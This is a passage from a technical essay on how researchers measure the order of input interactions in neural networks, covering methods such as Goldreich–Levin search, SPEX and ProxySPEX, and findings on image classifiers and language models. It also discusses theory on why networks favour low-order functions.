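of the total. Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, prove an equivalent result for continuous inputs. (Their lemma has 1/ρ as the base of a logarithm where it should have ρ.) They compared it with the bound from average sensitivity for four language models reading 256 tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. For the model RoBERTa, the bound on weight at degree 15 and above fell from 0.19 to 0.02. Their theory counts powers as well as inputs, so x₁² has degree 2 although it involves one input. This means that low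 weight at high degree implies low weight at high order, but high degree does not imply high order.

The stability is a polynomial in ρ whose coefficients are the weights at each order, so exact values at n + 1 different settings of ρ would determine all the weights. With sampling error, this fails at high orders because the curves ρᵏ are too similar.

For example, one function might have all its variance at order 20, and another might have half at order 18 and half at order 22. Their stabilities differ by at most 0.27% of the variance for any ρ between −1 and 1. If the output is always +1 or −1, just reducing the sampling error to that size takes about 135,000 pairs of runs. If only a tenth of the variance is at these orders, it takes 100 times as many. By contrast, the stabilities of functions of order 1 and order 2 differ by 25% of the variance at ρ = 0.5. Noise stability is therefore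 good for bounding the total weight above some order, but poor at showing how that weight is distributed among orders.

### The Goldreich–Levin search

Neither summary identifies which inputs interact. A search for individual terms can skip most subsets, because only a few can have large coefficients. If the output is always +1 or −1, the squared coefficients add up to 1, so at most 100 of them can be 0.1 or larger in absolute value. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which came out of cryptography in 1989, finds them as follows:

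1. Put all 2ⁿ subsets in one group.
2. Split the group into subsets that contain x₁ and subsets that don't, and estimate the sum of squared coefficients in each half.
3. Discard a half if its sum is too small to include a coefficient of the size sought.
4. Split each surviving group by x₂, then by x₃, and so on. After n rounds, each surviving group contains a single subset.

To find coefficients of 0.1 or more, the search keeps only groups with a sum of at least 0.01. At most 100 groups can meet this condition in any round, so the list stays short even though estimation error lets a few extra groups through.

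The algorithm depends on being able to estimate a group's sum without examining its members. After k rounds, a group consists of all subsets whose members among the first k inputs are exactly S. Draw random values z for the remaining inputs, and draw two independent sets of values, y and y′, for the first k. Then

sum for the group = average of f(y,z)·f(y′,z)·χ_S(y)·χ_S(y′)

For fixed z, the average of f(y,z)·χ_S(y) over y is the coefficient of S when f is treated as a function of the first k inputs alone. Since y and y′ are independent, the full product averages to the square of that coefficient. The coefficient is itself a function of z, with Fourier coefficients f̂(S ∪ T) for every subset T of the remaining inputs. By Parseval's identity, averaging its square over z gives Σ f̂(S ∪ T)², which is the sum we want.

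The order of a term makes no difference to this search, so a parity of 50 inputs is as easy to find as the effect of a single input with the same coefficient. Small coefficients are harder to find. A coefficient of 0.1 adds only its square, 0.01, to its group's sum, and estimating that sum with a standard error of 0.0025 takes 160,000 pairs of runs. The same runs serve every group in a round, but 100 inputs need 100 rounds, or 32 million runs in total. Searching for coefficients half as large takes 16 times as many runs.

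Large coefficients take far fewer queries to find. *Interpreting Training Aspects of Deep-Learned Error-Correcting Codes* (2023) applied the algorithm, with 10 to 800 queries, to a neural network that encodes messages. The estimates for one of the network's three output blocks settled quickly, probably because that block computes a parity, which puts all its weight on one term.

### Searching inside a network

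Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025), in *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*, adapt the algorithm to neurons within a network. They treat each neuron in a layer as on or off, and the score for one class as the output. Most random combinations of active neurons never occur in practice, and the network's response to them may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour. They therefore study a function that matches the network on activation patterns produced by real data and is zero on all other patterns.

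This change creates many spurious high-order terms. In one of their examples, only four patterns of five neurons occur. Across those patterns, the output equals each of x₃, x₄, x₁x₂ and x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅, so these terms all get the same coefficient. The output appears to involve a fifth-order interaction, although one neuron predicts it perfectly. The problem is severe in larger layers. If a function of 100 neurons is non-zero on only 10,000 patterns, no coefficient can account for more than 10,000/2¹⁰⁰ of the total weight, so there must be more than 10²⁶ non-zero coefficients.

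Reing and colleagues deal with this by adding a filter that rejects a candidate neuron if it is correlated with any product of neurons already in the set. This favours the simplest description that fits the observed patterns. But as with x₃ and x₁x₂x₃ earlier, we cannot tell from those patterns which description matches the network's computation.

In a test with four relevant inputs and 96 random ones, the terms found by the search were used to estimate each input's importance. With 1,000 samples per estimate, the result was 0.04 from the truth on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 for the best standard method. With 50 samples, the search reliably found only the largest coefficients.

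They also searched one layer of a RoBERTa model fine-tuned to classify emotions and found sets of up to four neurons. Changing the neurons in at least one of these sets altered the model's classification for 32.4% of 6,400 sentences. But changing neurons individually gave a different result from changing them as a group in only 0.96% of cases. The search clearly found neurons that affect the classification, but there is much less evidence that interactions between them do.

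### SPEX

SPEX, the method of Kang and colleagues, needs far fewer runs because it deliberately makes coefficients collide. Take four inputs and, instead of setting each one freely, choose two signs a and b and set

x₁ = a, x₂ = b, x₃ = ab, x₄ = a

Only four input patterns are now possible, and every parity reduces to 1, a, b or ab. The terms x₃, x₁x₂, x₂x₄ and x₁x₃x₄ all reduce to ab, so four model runs can give only the sum of their coefficients. If the function is sparse, meaning few of its coefficients are large, there is a good chance at most one of these four is large. The sum is then close to that coefficient.

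To identify the term, we can rerun the same four patterns with x₁ flipped, which reverses the sign of every term that contains x₁. If the sum changes sign, the large term is x₁x₂ or x₁x₃x₄. If flipping only x₂ also changes the sign of the original sum, the term is x₁x₂.

Flipping every input separately would take n extra sets of runs. SPEX saves runs by flipping several inputs at once. A term's sign then changes only if the term contains an odd number of the flipped inputs. SPEX takes the sets of inputs to flip from BCH codes, which engineers use to recover messages sent over noisy channels. About t·log₂ n of these group flips are enough to identify any set of up to t inputs.

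The smaller colliding terms can make some signs wrong, but the code can correct a limited number of these errors. The basic decoder succeeds whenever the order of the term plus the number of wrong signs is at most t. Kang and colleagues set t to 5 because most terms they encountered had order below 5. They also used a decoder that accounts for how clear each sign is. This decoder can sometimes succeed beyond the limit, so 5 is an approximate maximum order.

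The full algorithm uses three different random collision schemes, each with eight signs and therefore 256 sums. When it identifies a term in one scheme, it subtracts that term from the sums in all three. This may leave another term alone in its sum, so the decoder can identify it. The algorithm repeats this process, a form of message passing, until it finds no new terms.

The number of model runs is about

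3 · 2⁸ · 5 · log₂ n

which is roughly 25,000 for 100 inputs and 38,000 for 1,000. Butler and colleagues give a figure of about 20,000 runs for finding terms up to order 5 among 100 inputs. Going from 100 inputs to 1,000 adds only about half to the cost, and Kang and colleagues ran SPEX on texts with about 1,000 parts.

They judged each surrogate by its faithfulness (R²), the share of variance in the model's outputs on random masks that the surrogate reproduces. SPEX improved faithfulness by up to about 20% over methods that give each input a single score. For one question with 128 sentences of background text, its strongest third-order term consisted of the three sentences human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. This is encouraging, but *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the annotations are flat lists, whereas SPEX produces interactions.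 Agreement with the annotations shows that SPEX found relevant sentences, but doesn't show that it described their joint effect correctly. The paper also notes that the tests covered only a handful of datasets.

SPEX depends on sparsity. With only 256 sums in each scheme, thousands of similar-sized coefficients would collide everywhere, leaving the decoder no isolated terms to start from. Kang and colleagues based SPEX on an earlier sparse Fourier algorithm, which they report failed on every problem in their paper until they modified it.

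### ProxySPEX

ProxySPEX, by Butler and colleagues, replaces the specially designed masks with random ones and fits gradient-boosted trees to the model's outputs on them. A decision tree predicts the output through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether word 3 is present. Boosting adds up many small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The trees take little compute to run, and an exact procedure extracts their Fourier terms.

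The procedure works upwards from the ends of the tree. Suppose a tree first asks about xᵢ, then follows branch A if xᵢ = +1 and branch B if xᵢ = −1. Its output is

(A + B)/2 + xᵢ(A − B)/2

A and B are either constants or smaller trees, so applying this formula at each question gives the full expansion. For example, suppose a tree outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both +1, and 0 otherwise. The question about x₂ gives ½ + ½x₂, and applying the formula to the question about x₁ then gives ¼ + ¼x₁ + ¼x₂ + ¼x₁x₂. Each level of questions can raise the order by at most one, so trees of depth 3 cannot produce a term above order 3. Butler and colleagues tried depths of 3, 5 and unlimited, and chose between them by testing predictions on masks not used for fitting.

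Keeping only the largest terms, about 200 of them, was enough to preserve the faithfulness of the full set on film reviews and captioned images. ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX to reach the same R², but it was only about three times faster for a small language model and five times faster for a larger model that matches images with text.

Larger problems become feasible when few runs are needed. In one study, Butler and colleagues treated 50,000 training images as the parts, and each "run" was a network trained on a random half of them. They used 300,000 networks that other researchers had already trained, which is only about six per image. In another study, they looked for interactions among 96 attention heads with 5,000 runs, which took about two and a half hours.

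The saving depends on high-order terms being accompanied by large lower-order terms on subsets of the same inputs, a pattern that Butler and colleagues observed in language models. Tree fitting adds one question at a time, the one that most reduces the prediction error. If the function is x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, a question about x₁ reduces the error immediately. Once x₁ is fixed, x₂ has an effect of its own, and once x₂ is also fixed, so does x₃.

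If the function is only the parity of five inputs, splitting on any one input does not help the tree, because the output averages zero whether that input is +1 or −1. Further splits do not help either until the tree has split on four of the five inputs, so it would find the right inputs only by luck. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness on artificial functions made of ten random fifth-order terms with no lower-order ones, which boosted trees fitted poorly. SPEX does not need the lower-order terms, so it is better suited to such functions as long as their order stays within its decoding limit.

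### Successors from 2026

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduced ProxySHAP, which also fits boosted trees to masked outputs. It calculates Shapley and related interaction scores directly from the trees, without a Fourier expansion. The expansion can take time proportional to 4ᵈ for trees of depth d, so ProxySPEX has to limit the depth or discard terms. The direct calculation is orders of magnitude faster and can handle deep trees. Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP was generally more accurate than ProxySPEX for the same number of runs.

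ProxySHAP can also correct for interactions that the trees miss. It subtracts the trees' predictions from the model's outputs and estimates the interactions in the remainder by random sampling. This could recover a high-order term, but the sampling error grows quickly with the order and the number of inputs. Thies and colleagues show that for Shapley interactions of order k among n inputs, the variance of the estimate can grow in proportion to nᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of runs. With 100 inputs, the number of runs would need to be well above 100 for pairs, 10,000 for triples and 100 million for terms of order 5. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for problems with fewer than 30 inputs.

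The evidence for accuracy is also strongest at low orders and small sizes. Thies and colleagues could check every subset only for problems with up to 25 inputs, and their demonstration with more than 1,000 inputs covers pairs. For many of the larger tabular datasets, the model under study was tree-based, which allows an exact check but may favour a tree-based method. They acknowledge this and report that the advantage persists for other models, including language and image models.

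Other recent methods need fewer runs because they estimate fewer terms. Shapley values for single inputs depend only on terms of odd order, so *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) fits only those terms. It isolates them by pairing each mask with its opposite, because flipping every input reverses the sign of odd-order terms and leaves even-order terms unchanged. *ShapleyOG* (2026) applies the same idea with a different statistical model and chooses new masks based on earlier results. Both methods score individual inputs, but they discard every pairwise term, so they can't show how a model's behaviour is distributed across orders.

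Researchers can also study fewer inputs. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) argues that a small set of salient inputs is often enough to estimate the overall distribution of interactions. Researchers can then test every combination of those inputs, but the result depends on how they choose them. If they pick the inputs with the largest individual effects, they will leave out those that matter only in combination.

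### What random masks seldom reach

A surrogate can have a high R² on random masks but a large error on the original text. Random masks nearly always hide about half the parts, and with 100 parts the chance of drawing the complete text is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. The surrogate can therefore be wrong about texts with nearly all their words present, which are the ones people give to the model, without lowering its R² much.

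A surrogate can fit almost perfectly across random masks and still be far off on the full text when it misses a conjunction. Suppose a model's output rises by 1 when ten particular words are all present, and the rest of its output has a variance of 1 across random masks. If each word is kept with probability one half, all ten remain in only one mask out of 1,024, so the conjunction adds about 0.001 to the variance. A surrogate that omits the conjunction but is otherwise perfect has an R² of 0.999, yet its error on the full text is 1, about one standard deviation of the output.

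None of the searches would be likely to find this conjunction. Its weight is spread over 1,024 coefficients of about 0.001 each. Goldreich–Levin would need an enormous number of runs to detect coefficients that small, and SPEX would fail to separate them from the other colliding terms. ProxySPEX would have only about five examples of the effect in 5,000 random masks. More test masks help only up to a point. Kang and colleagues tested each surrogate on 10,000 masks, of which about ten would contain all ten words. For a conjunction of twenty words, the chance that any of the 10,000 masks contains them all is about 1%.

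## What order do trained networks turn out to use?

Researchers have measured interactions in image classifiers, small language models and networks trained on tables of data. Low orders usually account for most of the variance, but the share depends heavily on the task. Single words and pairs of words account for nearly all of a sentiment model's output on a short film review. When a language model answers questions about a passage, interactions among three or more words account for a large share of the variance.

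### Image classifiers

Owen and Hoyt pioneered measuring mean order in neural networks. They drew a classifier's inputs independently from 13 distributions and, as Hahn and colleagues report, found a mean order far below the number of inputs for all 13.

Hahn and colleagues then compared architectures on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). They varied principal components rather than pixels, and used the negative log-probability of the correct class as the output. The table gives their estimates after 120 epochs (passes through the training data). The number in a network's name is its number of layers, except for LeNet-5, an early design with only a few layers.

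| Network | Estimated mean order |
|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 2.97 |
| DenseNet-121 | 5.55 |
| ResNet-18 | 6.14 |
| ResNet-34 | 6.29 |
| ResNet-50 | 7.65 |
| ResNet-101 | 7.91 or 8.06 |
| ResNet-152 | 7.80 |

Among the ResNets, mean order rises with depth up to about 50 layers and then levels off. Hahn and colleagues give different values for ResNet-101 in two comparisons, so a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 between networks probably means little. In every network, mean order rose during training and then leveled off. LeNet-5's mean order rose mostly in the early epochs, while that of the deeper networks kept rising later.

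These values are far below 3,072, but networks have a low mean order even before training. Hahn and colleagues also measured a small network with random weights and 200 independent random inputs. Its mean order was 1.86 with the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero, and 1.05 with the smoother TanH. A function picked at random on 200 two-valued inputs would have a mean order of about 100. In these experiments, training raised the networks' mean order.

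The estimates also contain an error of unknown size. Hahn and colleagues report averages of 0.79 and 0.89 for two of LeNet-5's internal layers. Both are impossibly low for a true mean order, probably because the principal components are still partly dependent. The ranking of the networks may still be correct, but the estimates are not reliable to two decimal places.

Even an exact mean order is weak evidence about rare high-order terms. With a mean order of 8, terms of order 80 or more could hold up to 9% of the variance. Half a percent of the variance at order 1,000 would add about 5 to the mean order, so a ResNet's score of 8 might reflect many interactions of moderate order or a small share of the variance at very high orders.

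Networks do learn interactions when a task requires them. Hahn and colleagues trained a network to imitate Level E, a simulator of radiation leaking from a nuclear waste site, which has 12 inputs and is known for strong interactions between them. The network reproduced 97% of the variance and had a mean order of about 2.1. This is lower than LeNet-5's mean order, but much higher as a fraction of the number of inputs.

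### Language models

Most of the terms that SPEX recovered had order below 5, but its decoder rarely finds terms of higher order, so this is weak evidence about the order that trained networks use. The scores of a competing method, in the appendix by Kang and colleagues, are better evidence.

That method, the Faith-Banzhaf index, uses regression to fit every possible term up to a chosen order k, so its faithfulness (R²) estimates the share of variance at orders 1 to k. Subtracting each score from the next gives the share at each order. Kang and colleagues do not report these shares, but their average scores give the following estimates.

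| Model and task | Parts | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, film reviews | 8–15 words | 84% | 12% | 3% | 1% | under 1% |
| DistilBERT, film reviews | 16–31 words | 75% | 18% | 5% | not fitted | 2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Wikipedia questions | 8–15 sentences | 38% | 25% | 14% | 7% | 16% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Wikipedia questions | 16–31 sentences | 49% | 17% | 6% | not fitted | 28% |

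For short reviews, the output of DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, is very close to a sum of terms of order 3 or less, with a mean order of about 1.2. Llama 3.2 3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, has higher-order interactions on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. With 8 to 15 sentences, 16% of the variance lies above order 4, and the mean order is at least 2.4.

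Estimation error explains little of that 16%, because the fourth-order fit estimated at most 1,941 coefficients from more than 16,000 model runs. Estimation error explains more of the 28% in the last row, where the fit estimated up to about 5,000 coefficients from 21,504 runs.

The large remainder is surprising because people can answer each of these questions from at most three sentences. If the model's output depended only on those three, there would be no terms above order 3. One possible reason for the remainder is the output's logarithmic scale, which can turn a simple dependence into a more complicated one. Another is that the output may jitter slightly from one mask to the next for no systematic reason. This jitter would spread its variance over all orders, most of it near half the number of parts.

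A third task, DROP, consists of questions that involve counting, sorting or adding up facts in a paragraph, and here the parts were words. For paragraphs of 32 to 63 words, single words accounted for 29% of the variance and pairs for another 24%. The fit included every pair, so the missing 47% must come from higher orders or from estimation error. With about 2,000 coefficients and over 20,000 runs, estimation error could account for only a few percentage points. SPEX explained 58% of the variance. The other 42% could consist of many small terms of order 3 to 5 or of larger interactions that SPEX cannot decode.

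Results for longer inputs are harder to interpret. On film reviews, SPEX's R² fell from 1.00 for reviews of 8 to 15 words to 0.71 for reviews of more than 1,000 words, and the number of terms it found fell from about 370 to about 82. A 1,500-word review could easily have 1,500 small separate word effects, and 82 terms cannot capture them all, so the lower R² is not evidence that the model uses higher orders on longer texts. Over the same range, the R² of the best purely additive fit fell from 0.84 to 0.59, so interactions still mattered.

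Kang and colleagues also examined one closed model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, on a single altered version of the trolley problem. In this version, the runaway trolley is heading away from five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever, yet the model answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. Using SPEX, they found a fourth-order interaction between the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Together, these words recall the original problem, in which the trolley heads towards the people. This suggests that such a model can use a fourth-order interaction, but one prompt can't show how common that is.

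Llama 3.2 3B, which solved the same puzzle 11.8% of the time, showed a different pattern. Its strongest interactions included a third-order one among the words "you haven't yet", from a closing remark about not having stretched. Deleting that remark raised accuracy to 20.8%, even though the remark should make the correct answer more attractive. The increase is consistent with the interaction SPEX had found.

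### Do strong interactions come with weaker ones?

Butler and colleagues checked whether high-order terms usually come with lower-order ones, as ProxySPEX requires. They used 20 film reviews of 256 to 512 words, scored by DistilBERT, and 20 captioned images, scored by the image-and-text model CLIP. Each captioned image had 60 to 85 parts, counting patches and caption words. For each example, they ran SPEX until its R² exceeded 0.9, then examined the largest Fourier coefficients.

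Their main measure, the direct subset rate, checks whether strong terms contain smaller strong terms. For example, removing one input at a time from a strong term on {a, b, c} gives {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c}. If two of these three are also among the strong terms, {a, b, c} scores 2/3. The rate is the average score over all strong terms, and it stayed above 80% however many of the top terms they included.

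This number is less impressive than it looks, because single-input terms raise it automatically. Removing the only input from {a} leaves the empty set, whose coefficient is the mean output and is nearly always large, so {a} scores 1. Suppose the 100 strongest terms are the mean, 60 single inputs and 39 pairs, and that on average half of the single inputs in each pair are also strong. The mean and the single inputs score 1 each and the pairs average 0.5, so the rate is (61 + 19.5)/100, or about 80%, even though the rate for pairs alone is only 50%. We can't tell how much this effect raises the reported rate without knowing how many of the strong terms are at each order.

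A second measure in the appendix, the staircase rate, is more convincing. It is the share of strong terms that can be built up one input at a time through other strong terms, such as {a}, then {a, b}, then {a, b, c}. The rate was nearly 100% in all cases. Single-input terms pass this test automatically too, but a rate that high means that few of the strong terms are isolated high-order ones. A third, stricter measure, which requires every subset to be strong, fell somewhat as Butler and colleagues included more terms.

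Conjunctions alone would produce this pattern. The conjunction of three words has equal Fourier coefficients on all eight subsets, so it passes all three tests even though no word has an effect unless the other two are present. Someone who studies the words one at a time on the full text may therefore not understand the combination, even when the Fourier terms form a hierarchy. But the hierarchy does mean that, under random masks, the combination will usually also appear in lower-order terms, which is what ProxySPEX needs.

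The strong terms are also few. ProxySPEX needs to keep only about 200 coefficients, fewer than the number of words in a review of 256 to 512 words. But these coefficients preserve the faithfulness of the fitted trees, so they also leave out anything the trees missed.

Butler and colleagues tested the hierarchy itself only on DistilBERT and CLIP. The evidence for Llama is indirect, since ProxySPEX predicted Llama's outputs on HotpotQA and DROP better than an additive fit did. (They give the size of these Llama models as 8 billion parameters in the main text and 3 billion in the appendix.) The gain over the additive fit was roughly 15% to 25% across all four of their datasets.

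Butler and colleagues also studied Llama 3.1 8B, treating 96 attention heads in three neighbouring layers as the parts and accuracy on 120 history questions as the output. Interactions accounted for a larger share of the variance in deeper layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer. Some of these interactions may come from the experiment, because whenever the researchers switched off heads in a layer, they scaled up the output of the remaining ones to compensate. Each head's effect therefore depended on how many others were on. But they scaled the outputs this way at every depth, so this alone does not obviously explain the increase.

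### Sparse dividends and the theorem behind them

Another line of work counts Harsanyi dividends, which treat each interaction as an AND of its inputs. Deng and colleagues computed every dividend for five-layer networks trained on two tabular datasets, one on census incomes with 12 inputs (4,096 subsets) and one on television news with 10 inputs (1,024 subsets). Most dividends were close to zero, and only a few were large.

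Later studies often add OR interactions, which contribute to the output when at least one input in a set is present. Adding them can make a description much shorter. If a model responds to any of ten words that mean "excellent", one OR interaction describes this, while a description using only ANDs requires all 1,023 non-empty subsets, with alternating signs. But an output can be divided into an AND part and an OR part in many ways, and researchers choose a division that gives few terms. The length of an AND-OR description and the orders of its terms therefore depend partly on that choice.

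Computing every subset also restricts these studies to a few salient inputs, and a list of 12 words cannot reveal an interaction among 20.

*Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* offers a theorem that explains why dividends should be sparse. It has three conditions:

1. The network has no interactions above some order M.
2. On average, the network's confidence rises as more of the input becomes visible.
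3. Confidence does not collapse when part of the input is hidden. Keeping m′ parts instead of m preserves at least a fraction (m′/m)^p of it, for some constant p.

The main idea of the proof is fairly simple. Let u(m) be the average rise in output, compared with a fully masked input, when m of the n parts are visible. A random choice of m parts includes a given set of k parts with probability C(m,k)/C(n,k), so

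u(m) = Σ A_k · C(m,k) / C(n,k)

where A_k is the sum of all dividends of order k. By the first condition the sum stops at k = M, which makes u(m) a polynomial in m of degree at most M. By the third, u(m) is at most m^p times u(1), the average effect of one part on its own. A polynomial of fixed degree that stays within a limited range cannot have very large coefficients, so each A_k can grow no faster than about n^p.

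The number of possible sets of order k grows like n^k, which is much faster than n^p when k is larger than p. Most of these sets must then have dividends near zero, unless the dividends of a given order mostly cancel. If half of them were +1 and half were −1, for example, A_k would be zero no matter how many sets there were.

Sparsity depends largely on the first condition. Suppose a model reads 20 words, and each visible word adds 0.05 to the output. Suppose the output also includes a parity of all 20 words, which moves it up or down by 0.001. Average confidence still rises with every word, and the third condition holds with p = 1.1. Yet this small change to the output leaves the dividends far from sparse, because the parity adds a dividend of size 0.001 · 2^k to every set of k words. Over a million sets now have dividends larger than the effect of a single word, and the dividend of the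 full set is about 1,049.

Only the first condition rules this example out. The theorem assumes that very high orders are absent, so citing it as evidence that a trained network has none would be circular. The measured sparsity is better evidence, though for the census and television networks it covers at most 12 inputs.

### The U-shaped curve

Deng and colleagues (2025) surveyed the widest range of network types. They used the multi-order interaction I^(m), which is the average joint effect of two parts of the input when m others are visible. They averaged its absolute value over pairs and examples to get a strength for each context size m. They plotted this strength for several kinds of image networks, including convolutional networks and vision transformers; BERT and three related language models; networks that classify three-dimensional point clouds; and small networks trained on tables.

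All the curves were U-shaped. Interaction strength was high when less than a tenth or more than nine tenths of the other parts were visible, and much lower when about half were. The shape had appeared by the tenth epoch of training and persisted. Deng and colleagues conclude that networks learn interactions easily in small and large contexts but with difficulty in medium-sized ones.

They explain this through the updates that training makes to a network's weights. There are C(n−2, m) contexts of size m, a number that peaks when m is about half of n. If each context pulls the weights in an independent random direction, the pulls largely cancel when there are many of them. The predicted learning strength is proportional to

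(n − m − 1) / √C(n−2, m)

For an image cut into 256 patches, as in their 2021 experiments, this formula predicts that learning is about 10³⁸ times weaker for half-full contexts than for empty ones, a larger drop than any measured curve could show. Deng and colleagues get a good match by replacing n with a much smaller number, arguing that networks represent their inputs redundantly. They choose that number to fit the curve, so the match only weakly supports the explanation.

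The formula also predicts a lopsided curve, since the factor n − m − 1 falls from n − 1 to 1 as the context grows. For 12 inputs, learning should be 11 times weaker in the fullest context than in the empty one. Deng and colleagues note in the 2021 paper that the large-context end of the curve was higher for tabular data than for images. They suggest that tabular tasks force networks to learn large-context interactions, which may be right but is an addition to the theory.

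There is a simpler explanation to rule out first. The strength at each m is itself an average over contexts, and averages of many varying numbers tend to be small. Suppose that a pair's joint effect in each context were pure noise, independent from one context to the next. Averaging over C(n−2, m) contexts would shrink it by the square root of that number. For 12 inputs, the strengths at m = 0 to 5 would be in the proportions

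1 : 0.32 : 0.15 : 0.09 : 0.07 : 0.06

and would climb back to 1 at m = 10. This is a U-shaped curve from a function with no structure at all.

Independent noise explains the image network results less well. Deng and colleagues sampled 100 contexts for each pair and context size, so noise would shrink by a factor of 10 at nearly every size. The curve would spike at each extreme and be flat in between, at a tenth of its end values. But they describe strength as high anywhere below a tenth of n, a wider range than a single spike would cover.

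They also sampled new contexts for the same 100 pairs and found that the curve changed by less than 5% on average for two networks. By my calculation from the same set-up, pure noise would give an average change of at least 7%.

A less extreme version of the same explanation fits better. In terms of the Fourier expansion, the joint effect of i and j in context S is

Δᵢⱼ(S) = 4 Σ f̂({i,j} ∪ T) · χ_T(S)

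where T runs over all sets of other parts. To get I^(m), we average the parity χ_T over contexts of size m. With an empty or a full context there is only one context to average, so the parity counts in full, as +1 or −1. In a half-full context, about as many choices give +1 as −1, and the average is close to zero unless T is empty or contains nearly all the other parts.

Now suppose the coefficients have no consistent sign from one set to another. Every term that contains the pair then contributes to the typical size of I^(m) at both ends of the curve. In the middle, almost all of that size comes from the term for the pair alone.

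For example, a tenth of the squared weight could be on the pair and nine tenths on triples that contain it. If the typical strength (the root mean square) is 1 when none or all of the context is visible, it is 0.57 when a quarter is visible and 0.32 when half is. The curve is smooth and U-shaped, and no term has an order above 3.

Any function whose pairwise effects change from context to context without a consistent direction should therefore produce roughly the kind of curve that Deng and colleagues report, even without any special difficulty in learning. The obvious way to separate the two explanations would be to compare the trained networks with untrained ones, or with outputs shuffled between masks, but neither paper does this in its main text. Deng and colleagues can reshape the curve with extra training losses, so the measure does respond to what a network has learned, but this doesn't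 explain why ordinary training produces a U-shaped curve.

On this reading, a deeper dip means that a larger share of a pair's joint effect depends on parts outside the pair. Pairs in these networks therefore seem to take part in many interactions of order 3 or more. The mean order can still be low, because single-input effects, which hold most of the variance in a sentiment model, cancel out of the curve.

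### How far the measurements reach

The results are fairly consistent, even though they come from different measures. Fourier-based estimates put most of the variance at orders 1 and 2 for sentiment and at somewhat higher orders for question answering, and the image networks have mean orders between about 3 and 8. The noise-stability bound for RoBERTa also allows little variance at very high degrees. Nobody has found a trained network with most of its variance at very high orders, except where the task itself was a parity, as in one block of the error-correcting network.

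There is much less evidence for models like those people use today. DistilBERT, CLIP, LeNet and the ResNets all date from before 2022. The largest open model in these measurements has 8 billion parameters, and its measurements cover only interactions among attention heads, or among sentences and words in a few dozen examples. GPT-4o mini was measured on a single puzzle. None of the measurements covers a frontier model from late 2026 or a model working through a long, multi-step task.

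Results from small models could lead us to overestimate or underestimate the orders that large models use. Mean order levelled off among the deeper ResNets, which might suggest a limit. However, the share of variance above order 2 was about 4% for short film reviews and 37% for questions about a few sentences, so order may rise with the demands of the task. The model and the parts also differed between those two cases, so we can't tell which change caused the difference. If it was the task, the harder problems that people now give to language models could well involve higher orders than any of these measurements found.

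## Why would a network prefer low-order functions?

Hahn and colleagues found that networks tend to compute low-order functions even before training. An explanation therefore has to cover both how a network's design shapes its initial functions and how training changes them. It also has to define "simple", because researchers often mean different things when they report that networks prefer simple functions.

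### Three meanings of "simple"

When inputs are continuous, a simple function can mean one that changes slowly. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network fitted the low frequencies first, even when the highest-frequency wave was ten times as strong as the lowest. They called this tendency spectral bias. When they added random noise to a trained network's weights, the high frequencies also faded from its output sooner than the low ones, because a rapidly varying output needs a precise balance among the weights that most small changes upset.

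For two-valued inputs, "simple" usually means low order. It can also mean that the function has a short description, and Valle-Pérez, Mingard, Louis and colleagues argue that networks are biased toward functions that are simple in this sense. No algorithm can find the shortest description of every function, so researchers often compress a function's table of outputs and use the compressed size instead.

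The parity of 20 bits shows how these meanings can agree or differ. It has order 20, the highest possible, and a high frequency, because the output changes sign at every step as the number of +1s rises from 0 to 20, making ten full waves. If the network instead receives a single input z, the fraction of bits that are +1, the same function becomes cos(20πz), which has the same ten waves but order 1. Its description is short in both versions ("multiply all the bits"). Conversely, a weighted sum of 20 bits has order 1, but describing it may require listing 20 unrelated weights.

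### Why high orders take longer to learn

The clearest link between training and order comes from the theory of very wide networks. When a network takes a training step on an input y, its output on another input x also changes, and the kernel K(x, y) measures how strongly the step affects that output. In a very wide network trained with small steps, the kernel hardly changes during training, so it determines what the network learns and how quickly.

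Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, worked out what this means for two-valued inputs. In a wide, fully connected network with random initial weights, K(x, y) depends only on how many of the n inputs have the same value in x and y. We can write it as Φ(a), where a is the average of the products xᵢyᵢ. Averaging the kernel against a parity then gives back the same parity, multiplied by a number:

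average over y of K(x, y)·χ_S(y) = μₖ·χ_S(x), where k = |S|

To see why, let zᵢ = xᵢyᵢ. Then yᵢ = xᵢzᵢ, so χ_S(y) = χ_S(x)·χ_S(z), and we can take χ_S(x) outside the average, which leaves the average of Φ(a)·χ_S(z) over all z. Since reordering the inputs doesn't change a, this average depends on the size of S but not on its members. The parities are therefore eigenfunctions of the kernel, and all parities of order k share the eigenvalue μₖ.

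The eigenvalue μₖ determines how quickly the network learns coefficients of order k. If the training data cover all inputs equally, each step of gradient descent with step size α multiplies the remaining error in such a coefficient by 1 − 2αμₖ. When αμₖ is small, an eigenvalue 100 times smaller means about 100 times as many steps to reduce the error by the same factor.

For example, suppose Φ(a) = eᵃ and there are 100 inputs. Raising the order by one divides the eigenvalue by about 100, so a pair takes about 100 times as long to learn as a single input, and a triple about 10,000 times as long. Yang and Salman prove that, for any fixed order k, the eigenvalue generally shrinks in proportion to 1/nᵏ as the number of inputs n grows.

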